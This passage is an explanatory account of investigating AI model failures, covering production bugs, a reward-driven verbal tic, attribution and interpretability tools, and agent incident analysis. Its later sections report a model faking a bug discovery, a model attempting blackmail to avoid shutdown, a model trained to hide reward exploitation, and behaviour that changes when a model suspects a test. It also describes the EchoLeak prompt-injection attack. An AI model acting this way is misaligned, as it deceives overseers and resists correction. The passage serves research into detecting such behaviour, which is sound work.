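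The second bug came from a faulty configuration, deployed on 25 August to servers that use Google's TPU chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A few people who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the replies, and some generated code contained obvious errors. Engineers reversed the change on 2 September.

The third was harder to find. Claude picks each token at random from the most likely candidates. On TPUs, the calculation that ranks them runs across several chips, and some parts used 16-bit numbers while others used 32-bit numbers. The parts could therefore rank different tokens first, and the most likely token sometimes dropped out of the list. Engineers had noticed a case of this in December 2024 and added a workaround.

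In late August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, thinking they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding a different bug, in a shortcut for quickly finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut gave completely wrong results for certain configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after the shortcut, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

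Engineers confirmed this third bug in Haiku 3.5 and found that complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with it. They also suspected it in Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution, but they could not reproduce the bug.

Ordinary tests could miss the routing bug in its first weeks. Suppose a model normally answers 90% of 1,000 test questions correctly. If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong server and half of those answers turn from right to wrong, the score falls by about 0.4 percentage points. That drop would be hard to notice, because the score would typically vary by about 1 point between random sets of 1,000 questions. But a user stuck on a wrong server could get bad answers for a whole session.

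Anthropic gives further reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer may still pass a test. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the faults harder to reproduce. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but engineers didn't immediately connect the jump with that day's change to how work was routed, because the change was so ordinary. A release log is most useful for tracing such faults if it includes changes that nobody expects to affect answers.

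### Three changes to Claude Code

In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a new wave of complaints. Many developers said that Claude increasingly ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes in complex work. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explained on 23 April that this time engineers had traced the problems to three changes in the product layer.

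Claude Code sets how much effort the model puts into reasoning. On 4 March the company lowered the default from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort had produced slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Users could raise the setting again, and the company added notices to remind them, but most kept the medium default. The company reversed the decision on 7 April.

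The second change affected the model's earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally sends this reasoning back with each new message so that the model has the reasons for its previous edits. On 26 March programmers released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. The model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it repeat itself and pick odd tools. The bug also stopped the program from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes explains separate complaints that usage limits ran out too fast. Programmers fixed the bug on 10 April.

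The third change was a line the company added to the system prompt on 16 April, when it released Opus 4.7, which was rather wordy. The company told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final reply unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had found no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the engineers withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

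Removing one line and rerunning the same test is an intervention, so this is the clearest causal evidence of the three. But it is one of several tests, and when people run many tests, one may show a drop by chance. The same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation.

The changes overlapped only briefly. For people who installed each update promptly, the dates work out as follows.

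| Dates in 2026 | Changes in effect |
|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Lower default effort |
| 26 March to 6 April | Lower default effort, and lost reasoning in resumed sessions |
| 7 to 9 April | Lost reasoning in resumed sessions |
| 10 to 15 April | None of the three |
| 16 to 20 April | Brevity instruction |

Someone who complained on 10 March and someone who complained on 18 April might describe the same decline but have been affected by entirely different causes. The first change didn't affect users who had set the effort to high themselves, and the second didn't affect those who never left a session idle for an hour. Anyone who read all the complaints together would see a long, vague decline. If users with up-to-date software had kept complaining during the six days without any of the three changes, that would have pointed to another cause. Anthropic doesn't report how many complaints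 it received in those days.

Internal tests missed the changes for different reasons. The tests of the brevity instruction covered too little. The reasoning bug got past human and automated reviews, automated tests, and everyday use by staff. Many staff were not using the public version of Claude Code, and two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. Once engineers started looking, they took more than a week to confirm the cause. They later had two Claude models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not find it.

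Anthropic called resumed sessions a "corner case", but the programmer Simon Willison estimated that he spends more time in them than in new ones. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), he counted 11 open on his computer. Tests that used only new sessions would miss most of his work.

The company has since promised to have more of its staff use the public version, run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the prompt, and release risky changes gradually. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions a Reddit user who, after the company had withdrawn the brevity instruction, found similar wording in the prompt. A public log of prompt versions would let anyone check this.

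### A user's own logs

Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, complained publicly before Anthropic published its findings. According to TechRadar, she wrote on Claude Code's GitHub page that the tool "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks" and that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences. InfoQ credits her with an analysis of 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls.

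In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a programmer who posts as benvanik (2026) published the same three figures and explained that Claude had produced the report from his data. The figures therefore seem to come from one engineer's work on four projects, analysed by the model he was complaining about.

The most useful measurement is the number of files Claude read per edit. It was 6.6 between 30 January and 12 February, 2.8 in the following weeks, and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. Both measurements come from counts of actions, so they don't depend on anyone's impression of quality.

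According to InfoQ, the symptoms closely fit Anthropic's three causes, but the dates fit much less well. The data end on 1 April, before the brevity instruction existed and only a week after the reasoning bug appeared. The lower effort setting began on 4 March and may explain some of the later decline, but the ratio had already fallen by more than half in February.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, suggested another possible cause. Opus 4.6 had launched on 9 February with "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to reason. Cherny said this and the lower effort setting were the two changes that would have affected the depth of reasoning. Anthropic's later post-mortem doesn't list adaptive thinking among the causes.

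In the report itself, benvanik instead blamed a change in early March, when Claude Code gradually stopped showing users the model's reasoning, and wrote that this "correlates precisely" with the fall in quality. Cherny replied that the change affected only the display, not the reasoning. By benvanik's own estimate, the typical length of reasoning had already dropped 67% by late February, when users could still see all of it, so hiding the reasoning can't have caused that drop.

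Some of the report's other comparisons lack a proper baseline. Benvanik wrote a script that stopped Claude whenever it used phrases such as "should I continue?" or "known limitation". The script fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, a figure the press repeated. But he built the script because the behaviour had started, and added each phrase after a particular incident, so the earlier zero may only mean that the script did not exist yet. Running the same list of phrases over February's transcripts would give a fair comparison.

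The good period also provides much less data. Judging from the percentages, it included about 1,200 edits, against about 15,000 between 8 and 23 March. Claude had also deleted most of the engineer's January logs. The number of reads per edit fell from 21.8 in the last week of January to 6.3 the week after, so it varied widely even when he was happy. In early March he also went from running at most three sessions at once to running five to ten or more, across ten projects. That can't explain a decline that began in February, but it makes the March data hard to interpret.

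A smaller investigation in the same discussion got closer to a cause. A user sent the identifiers of five bad conversations, and Cherny checked the company's records of them. Every request had used high effort, which ruled out the default effort setting as the cause. Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested turning off adaptive thinking. One person reported a huge improvement, but the user who had supplied the conversations soon reported similar failures with it off.

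This was a rough intervention with a mixed result, and nobody controlled which tasks people tried. A better test would give Claude the same February tasks many times, with adaptive thinking on and off, and count the errors. The logs are good evidence that Claude Code changed for this engineer in February, and Anthropic's three causes don't explain that change.

### The goblins

OpenAI had to examine its models' training when they developed a habit of mentioning goblins, as *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains. Nobody in the Anthropic cases had to do this.

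In November 2025 users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in tone, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few responses asked them to include the word. Its use had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and that of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming. After GPT-5.4 came out the following year, mentions of the creatures multiplied, and a second investigation split the traffic by setting.

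ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and one of them, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that asked for playful language. It produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses produced the remaining 33.3%, so the ratio between the two rates is:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

Responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often with the Nerdy personality as without it. This was a strong lead but still a correlation. The prompt itself could have encouraged mentions of goblins, and people who choose a nerdy personality may talk more about fantasy games.

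The habit had grown from one model to the next, so the researchers suspected the training. Within each task, they compared outputs the model had produced during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned the creatures.

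Comparing answers to the same task removes the objection about fantasy games. It doesn't show that the word itself raised the score, because an answer that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways. A researcher could check by replacing only the word "goblin" with a duller one and scoring the answer again. OpenAI doesn't report such a test or the size of the score differences.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. The researchers tracked these mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. They concluded that the habit had probably spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general style. The similar increases are consistent with that, but something else in the training could have caused both.

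OpenAI also describes a loop that could have strengthened the habit. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain goblins, so the model learns to mention goblins more often. Trainers then use some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes goblins more likely still. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were appropriate. The search confirms that the data contained the kind of examples the loop requires, but not how much the loop contributed to the habit.

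OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The drop doesn't show what caused the habit, because the intervention was on the setting. If responses to all Nerdy users had then mentioned goblins at the ordinary rate, total mentions would have fallen by about 66% whatever the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting in public use and still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, which suggests that the habit was by then in the parameters.

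For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, staff added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins. They also published a command that removes the instruction. Anyone can use it to test whether the instruction works, though the test wouldn't reveal where the habit came from.

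OpenAI reports no result from a training run without the reward. The best test would be two runs from the same starting point that differ only in that reward, perhaps with a small model to save money. Since OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the data, a successor without the goblins wouldn't show which change worked. The reward is still the best explanation, because the evidence from the setting, the scores and the training curves all fits it.

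### Tracing an output to training examples

Searching for "goblin" works because the word is distinctive. No such word identifies overconfidence, so trainers would like a more general way to find the training examples that led to an output.

OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds long passages in a model's reply that also occur word for word in the training text, and shows the documents that contain them. A prepared index lets it search trillions of tokens in seconds. Running it requires the full training data, which outsiders lack for most commercial models. The tool misses paraphrases. A match also doesn't prove that the document caused the reply, because the model may have learned a common phrase from thousands of other pages.

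Influence functions address the causal question more directly: how would this output change if one training example had counted a little more? For the small loan formula, an analyst could remove each old loan in turn, fit the formula again and look at the new score. Nobody can afford to retrain a large language model once for every document. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang showed in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) how to estimate the answer without retraining. For a training example *z* and an output *t*, the estimate is:

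influence of *z* on *t* = −∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

*L* is the loss, a number that is low when the model gives a text a high probability. ∇*L* lists how much the loss would change with a small change in each parameter. *H* describes how the loss over the whole training set curves as the parameters change, and therefore how strongly the other examples keep the parameters from moving. A negative result means that giving *z* more weight would have made *t* more likely.

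*H* has one row and one column per parameter, so for a billion parameters it has a billion billion entries. Researchers have to approximate it, and they also need ∇*L*(*z*) for every training example they consider. Roger Grosse and colleagues did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). In the larger models, the most influential texts often shared an idea with the output rather than its wording. But the estimated influence fell almost to zero when the researchers reversed the order of key phrases.

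The formula assumes that training has settled at a stable minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of large networks. Samyadeep Basu, Phillip Pope and Soheil Feizi found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021) that the estimates can be poor for deep networks and depend on details of their training. An investigator who finds a suspicious example this way should still remove it, or a group like it, and retrain a smaller model to see whether the behaviour changes.

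In the goblin case, these methods might have identified the model-written examples in the fine-tuning data. They would not have directly identified the reward, which is a score and not a text, so a trainer would still have had to ask where those examples came from.

### Records of an agent's actions

The cause of a failure can lie in more places when a model can act. An AI agent carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a programming environment, so the cause may be in a web page that the agent read. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields to such cases and sorts possible causes into three types.

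| Type of factor | What it covers | Records that help most |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and the code that connects the model to its tools | System prompts, logs from the connecting code, documentation and change logs |
| Contextual | The task, the tools, and the information the agent receives | User prompts, web pages or emails the agent read, tool versions and error messages |
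| Cognitive | Failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action | The agent's written reasoning, its replies and its actions |

An example of a system factor is the 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI thought the flattery might have come from several changes that had each looked beneficial. The word "cognitive" describes visible errors and implies nothing about a human-like mind. For example, if a programming agent adding payments to a website creates a second copy of a function, it has failed to notice the first. Identifying that error shows an investigator where the task went wrong, but not why. Ezell and colleagues say that cognitive errors arise from system and contextual factors, so the investigator still has to look for those. The agent's written reasoning can help, though it doesn't always match what produced the action.

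The scheme's worked example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported to Microsoft in 2025. An attacker could hide instructions in an email, and Copilot would then reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The email was a contextual factor, and the software's failure to filter it was a system factor. Public information doesn't show whether the model treated the hidden text as a request from the user or identified it as malicious and followed it anyway. To find out, investigators would have to ask for the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the history of Copilot's defences. This one example doesn't show that the scheme helps people find causes more reliably.

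Ezell and colleagues recommend that every incident report state the exact version of the model and system, the settings and the tools, with private details removed from any logs. Developers should keep the full logs and a record of changes, and give them to investigators when an incident is serious. They should also be ready to give investigators access to the same version to rerun the incident.

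The need for logs conflicts with privacy, as it did for Anthropic's engineers in 2025. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept the inputs and outputs of its business customers for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered to keep nothing for some customers. If a customer under the 30-day rule first complains six weeks after a problem, the exact text that reached the model may already be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where a failure would do more harm, for example when an agent can spend a user's money.

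## Looking inside the model

Logs show a model's inputs and outputs, but not how the model got from one to the other. To find that out, investigators can use feature attribution, which divides responsibility for one output among the inputs. They can also examine the numbers that a network computes between input and output. Many attribution tools require only permission to run the model, so a deployer such as the bank may be able to use them. Examining the internal numbers requires the parameters, which often only the model's builder has.

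### Dividing a decision among its inputs

SHAP, a popular attribution tool that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a formula from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 as a fair way for the members of a group to share what they earn together. Each member's share is the average amount they add to the earnings by joining, taken over every order in which the members could join one at a time.

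In SHAP, the members are the model's inputs. The analyst chooses a baseline, such as a typical applicant, and replaces the baseline's values one at a time with those of the real applicant. The Shapley value of input *i* is the average change in the output when *i* is the input being replaced:

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that doesn't contain *i*. *n* is the total number of inputs, and |*S*| is the number in *S*. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. The Shapley values always add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for the baseline.

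Suppose a lender refuses only people who have both a low income and missed payments, and the baseline applicant has neither. A refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0. If the analyst starts from the baseline and lowers the income first, the output stays at 0 until the missed payments are added, so the missed payments get all the credit for the change to 1. In the opposite order, income gets all the credit. Averaged over the two orders, each factor gets one half.

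If instead either factor alone is enough for a refusal, whichever one the analyst changes first gets the whole 1, so each factor again averages one half. The Shapley values are the same, but the applicants need different advice. An applicant can get the loan by fixing either factor when refusal requires both, but has to fix both when one is enough for a refusal.

The loan formula from the earlier example adds its terms, so the order makes no difference. The refused applicant earns 30 thousand, has missed 2 payments and scores −1.3. The table compares this applicant with two possible baselines.

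| Baseline | Baseline's score | Contribution of income | Contribution of missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40, 1 missed payment | 0.1 | 0.05 × (30 − 40) = −0.5 | −0.9 × (2 − 1) = −0.9 |
| Income 70, 1 missed payment | 1.6 | 0.05 × (30 − 70) = −2.0 | −0.9 × (2 − 1) = −0.9 |

The main reason depends on the comparison, as it did with the colleague and the neighbour in the earlier example. It is the missed payments when the baseline is a typical applicant earning 40 thousand, but income when the baseline is someone earning 70 thousand. A letter that gives "the main reason" without the baseline hides the analyst's choice, and a lender that preferred to talk about income could pick a baseline that made income the main reason.

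With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets *S*, so for many models SHAP has to estimate its values from a sample of those sets. SHAP can also combine two people's input values into an applicant who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The model's output for that applicant still counts towards the result, even though the training data may have contained nothing similar.

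### What the tests found

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested attribution methods that produce saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a classifier. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what the network had learned. A map that depended on that learning should have changed completely, but maps from some methods, including Guided Backpropagation, hardly changed. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. People probably found them convincing because they traced the object in the picture.

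Other methods passed, including plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. But passing shows only that a map depends on the model's parameters, and the map could still misrepresent them.

LIME, another common tool, makes many slightly altered copies of an input, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that used race to decide real cases but switched to a rule based on a harmless feature for the artificial cases these tools create. The tools' explanations often pointed to the harmless feature. An auditor who relies on such a tool therefore has to trust that the builder hasn't designed the model to defeat the tool.

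In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed about which features mattered most. They also interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom regularly ran into such disagreements. When asked how they settled them, many data scientists described personal rules of thumb, such as preferring a favourite method. The methods may disagree because they measure different things, as the two baselines do, so disagreement doesn't prove that any of them is wrong, but someone who picks the more familiar result still hasn't found out what it measures.

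Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). It covers methods, including SHAP, whose contributions add up to the output's difference from the baseline and which explain the sum of two models by adding their explanations. For sufficiently flexible models, such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at questions like whether raising an input slightly would raise the output.

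An input can receive the same attribution whether a small change to it would help or hurt the applicant. Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone, giving 0.1 at 40 thousand and −0.4 at 30 thousand. For an applicant earning 30 thousand, compared with a baseline of 40 thousand, the contribution of income must be −0.5 because income is the only input. If the score rises steadily between those points, a raise from 30 to 32 thousand helps the applicant. If the score first dips to −0.6 at 32 thousand and then climbs, the same raise hurts. The attribution is −0.5 in both cases, but an analyst could tell them apart by running the model at 32 thousand. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise found that running the model repeatedly can beat attribution once somebody has defined the question precisely.

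The theorem describes what can go wrong, not how often it does. For the loan formula, whose score follows a straight line, the attributions correctly predict the effect of a raise.

Earlier proofs showed that even exactly calculated SHAP scores can mislead about which features influence a decision more. In *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025), Olivier Létoffé, Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva propose a new definition that avoids the known cases. The analyst still has to choose a comparison and check what a change would do.

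The research field has been slower to change. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. About 77% proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test whether explanations were faithful, and only 11% included a user study. The classifications are rough, since the model agreed with the researchers on 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand, but the gap between new methods and user studies is far too wide for such errors to explain.

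### How people use the tools

Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020). Most organisations that used explanations gave them to their own engineers for debugging the model, and few gave them to the people affected by the model's decisions.

Engineers can also misread explanations of a model. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists work with SHAP and with an interpretable model that came with its own plots. The researchers had planted common faults in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of some high earners with the average, 38, as people often do when ages are missing, which produced a spike in the predictions at that age. Some participants used the plots to explain away such oddities. The researchers then surveyed 197 data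 scientists and found that many trusted the tools too much and few could describe the plots accurately. Someone maintaining a lending model might make the same mistake and report that 38-year-olds are good borrowers, when the pattern comes from how missing ages were filled in.

More recent studies suggest that people still rely on much the same tools. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people, most of them in industry, who work on explaining software that processes text. Eight used SHAP-based methods and seven used LIME. Eleven found their methods insufficient for their goals. They had trouble judging whether an explanation was good, partly because they had no correct one to compare it with. Several also found it hard to explain results to clients.

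Many of the interviewees' projects sorted texts into categories, for example to detect hate speech. For these tasks, an attribution tool can divide a single score among the words of the text. But a chatbot's reply contains hundreds of tokens, each with its own probability. Interviewees considered their usual tools infeasible for large language models.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used methods that explain a model after training. Twenty-four were academics and six worked in industry, so the results reflect research projects more than companies. People could choose several answers to most questions.

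| Question | Answers from the 34 respondents |
|---|---|
| Which methods? | 24 used feature attribution, with 16 different techniques; 4 used mechanistic interpretability |
| Why that method? | 18 said it was easy to use or well documented, 16 that it was popular, 10 that rigorous research supported it |
| How did you check it? | 15 compared it with expert knowledge, 12 used a clear metric, 4 ran a user study, 8 didn't check |
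| What was difficult? | 15 did not know how to check the quality, and 15 had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to users |
| Did it help? | 15 said significantly and 11 said moderately |

Five of the eight who didn't check assumed that the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. But a plausible explanation of a faulty model will also match expectations and hide the fault. Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge carries a similar risk. A doctor can confirm that a highlighted symptom is relevant to the disease, but not that the model used it.

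The 26 favourable answers are encouraging but weak evidence, because people who had found the methods useful may have been more willing to take part. People can also like a tool they misunderstand, as Kaur and colleagues found. Another nine respondents had used only interpretable models, and seven of them said that this had helped significantly. Nine people are too few for a firm comparison, but they had the advantage of not needing to check a separate explanation against the model.

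### Finding features and circuits

A language model computes a long list of numbers for each token it reads, and every layer of the network updates that list. Researchers call the list at a given point an activation. A single number in the list often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are combinations of numbers that represent something recognizable, such as a city or a mistake in code. Each feature is a direction in the space of possible activations.

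A researcher who already knows what to look for can fit a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations. To look for flattery, for example, she collects activations from texts that flatter the reader and texts that don't, then fits the probe to tell them apart. If it also works on new texts, the activations contain information about flattery, though the model may not use that information in its reply.

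When the researcher doesn't know what to look for, she can train a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *h* is the activation, *b* is a constant, the *d*s are the directions in the dictionary, and the *f*s are their strengths. Training penalizes both poor copies of *h* and the use of many directions at once, so nearly all the *f*s are zero for any one token. A person or another language model then names a direction by reading the texts on which it is strongest.

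The name given to a feature is a guess, and an intervention can test it. The researcher makes the feature stronger or weaker while the model runs and watches the output. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers strengthened a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that they had named after the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature can influence the output, but not that it caused any particular answer in ordinary use.

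To explain one particular answer, researchers look for a circuit, a group of connected features that together carry out a computation. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They worked roughly as follows:

1. They trained a substitute for part of the network, built from 30 million features.
2. They ran a prompt and recorded which features were active. They added a correction wherever the substitute differed from the original, so that the two gave the same output.
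3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The result is an attribution graph.
4. They removed weak connections and grouped features with similar meanings.
5. They returned to the original model, changed a group of features and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This result is much stronger evidence for the graph's account than a label alone, because a wrong account of the steps would probably not have predicted the new answer.

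Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graph covered only a small part of the computation. The method also takes as given which earlier tokens the model draws information from, so it can miss an explanation that lies in that choice. The corrections in step 2 stand for parts of the computation that nobody has explained. The method will therefore probably not give a maintainer a satisfying account of a single strange reply.

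Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly against simpler methods. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary probes were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and it gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in its research. In *AxBench* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared ways of controlling a model's output and found that writing an instruction in the prompt worked better than adjusting features. Sparse autoencoders may still help someone who doesn't know what to look for, but a maintainer with a specific suspicion should try a probe or a prompt first.

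### A search for a planted objective

Researchers rarely know the true reason for a model's behaviour, so they can't easily tell whether a tool has found it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues avoided this problem by planting a reason themselves. They trained a model on invented documents about odd biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. They also trained it to exploit some of these biases and to conceal this. One bias described in the documents was a preference for recipes with chocolate, and the trained model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

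Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three that had its parameters and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data.

The result supports giving investigators more access, but it doesn't show which kind of access made the difference. The same three teams had both the parameters and the data, and the training documents described the biases openly. Only one team was in the other condition, so skill or luck could also have mattered. A cleaner test would give some teams only the parameters and others only the data.

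The game was also easier than real work in one respect, because the teams knew there was something to find. OpenAI's staff didn't know this when they first counted goblins.

### Reading out words before the model produces them

The strongest results of 2026 come from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They describe a tool called the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation in the middle of the network into a ranked list of words. For each layer *l*, it uses the average

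*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*_final ÷ ∂*h*ₗ

where *h*ₗ is the activation at that layer and *h*_final is the activation in the last layer, which determines the next token. The derivative measures how much a small change at layer *l* would alter the last layer, at the same token or any later one. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by *J*ₗ and applying the model's own final step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. High-scoring words are those that an activation of this kind tends to make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

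For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried this on 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

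The direction for "spider" might already contain some of "8", in which case the swap would replace the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the numbers themselves at different depths. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number.

In another experiment, the model read passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task. When the researchers swapped it for "French", the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A word can appear in the readout without influencing the behaviour under investigation, and maintainers can find out whether it does only by intervening.

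Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens in safety tests. In one, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software, inserted one itself and presented it as a discovery. The word "fake" ranked highly in the lens's output as the model wrote that it would "add" the bug, before it had written any word related to deception.

In another test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it material to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Words such as "fictional" appeared in the readout, and the model often wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. The researchers removed the directions for such words and ran the scenario 180 times. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. It attempted blackmail in 13 runs, compared with none of 180 before the change, so an evaluator who had watched only the unaltered model would have put the rate at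 zero. The model still declined in most of the altered runs, so signs of a test were only part of the reason for its good behaviour.

The researchers then gave ordinary requests, such as "What is 17 times 23?", to the model with the planted objective and read its activations just as it began to answer. "Reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the 25 highest-ranked words, but never in a version of the model without the objective. Neither word appeared with the logit lens, an older tool that skips the correction *J*ₗ.

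The researchers had an easier task than Marks's teams because they knew which two words to count. An auditor would have seen them in a list dominated by "ai", "chat" and "assistant" and might have passed over them. The words could also reflect the text a model was trained on. In a different model, words such as "fake" and "trick" were already common after it was trained on documents about cheating, before later training in which it learned to cheat at programming tasks. A maintainer who treated such words as proof could have concluded too early that the model was cheating.

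Anthropic ran most of these experiments on its own models. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with published parameters (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). He adds that the lens seems to work well when calculated from as few as ten short prompts, which requires little enough computation to be practical for very large models.

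Nanda expects the lens to be most useful for suggesting hypotheses. He also expects many false positives and missed concepts, and wouldn't be surprised if it were no help in a given investigation. One reason is that each entry in the list is a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as two separate words, and an idea with no short name may not appear at all. Some readouts made no sense even to the researchers who built the tool.

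### What a maintainer may conclude

| Tool | What a result supports | Check before acting on it |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the model with one input changed | How the output responds to that change in this case | Try the same change on other cases |
| Shapley values | How the inputs share the difference from one baseline | Use a second baseline, then change the top input and rerun |
| Saliency map | Which parts of the input the method highlights | Randomize the parameters and see whether the map changes |
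| Probe | The activations contain certain information | Remove that direction and see whether the behaviour changes |
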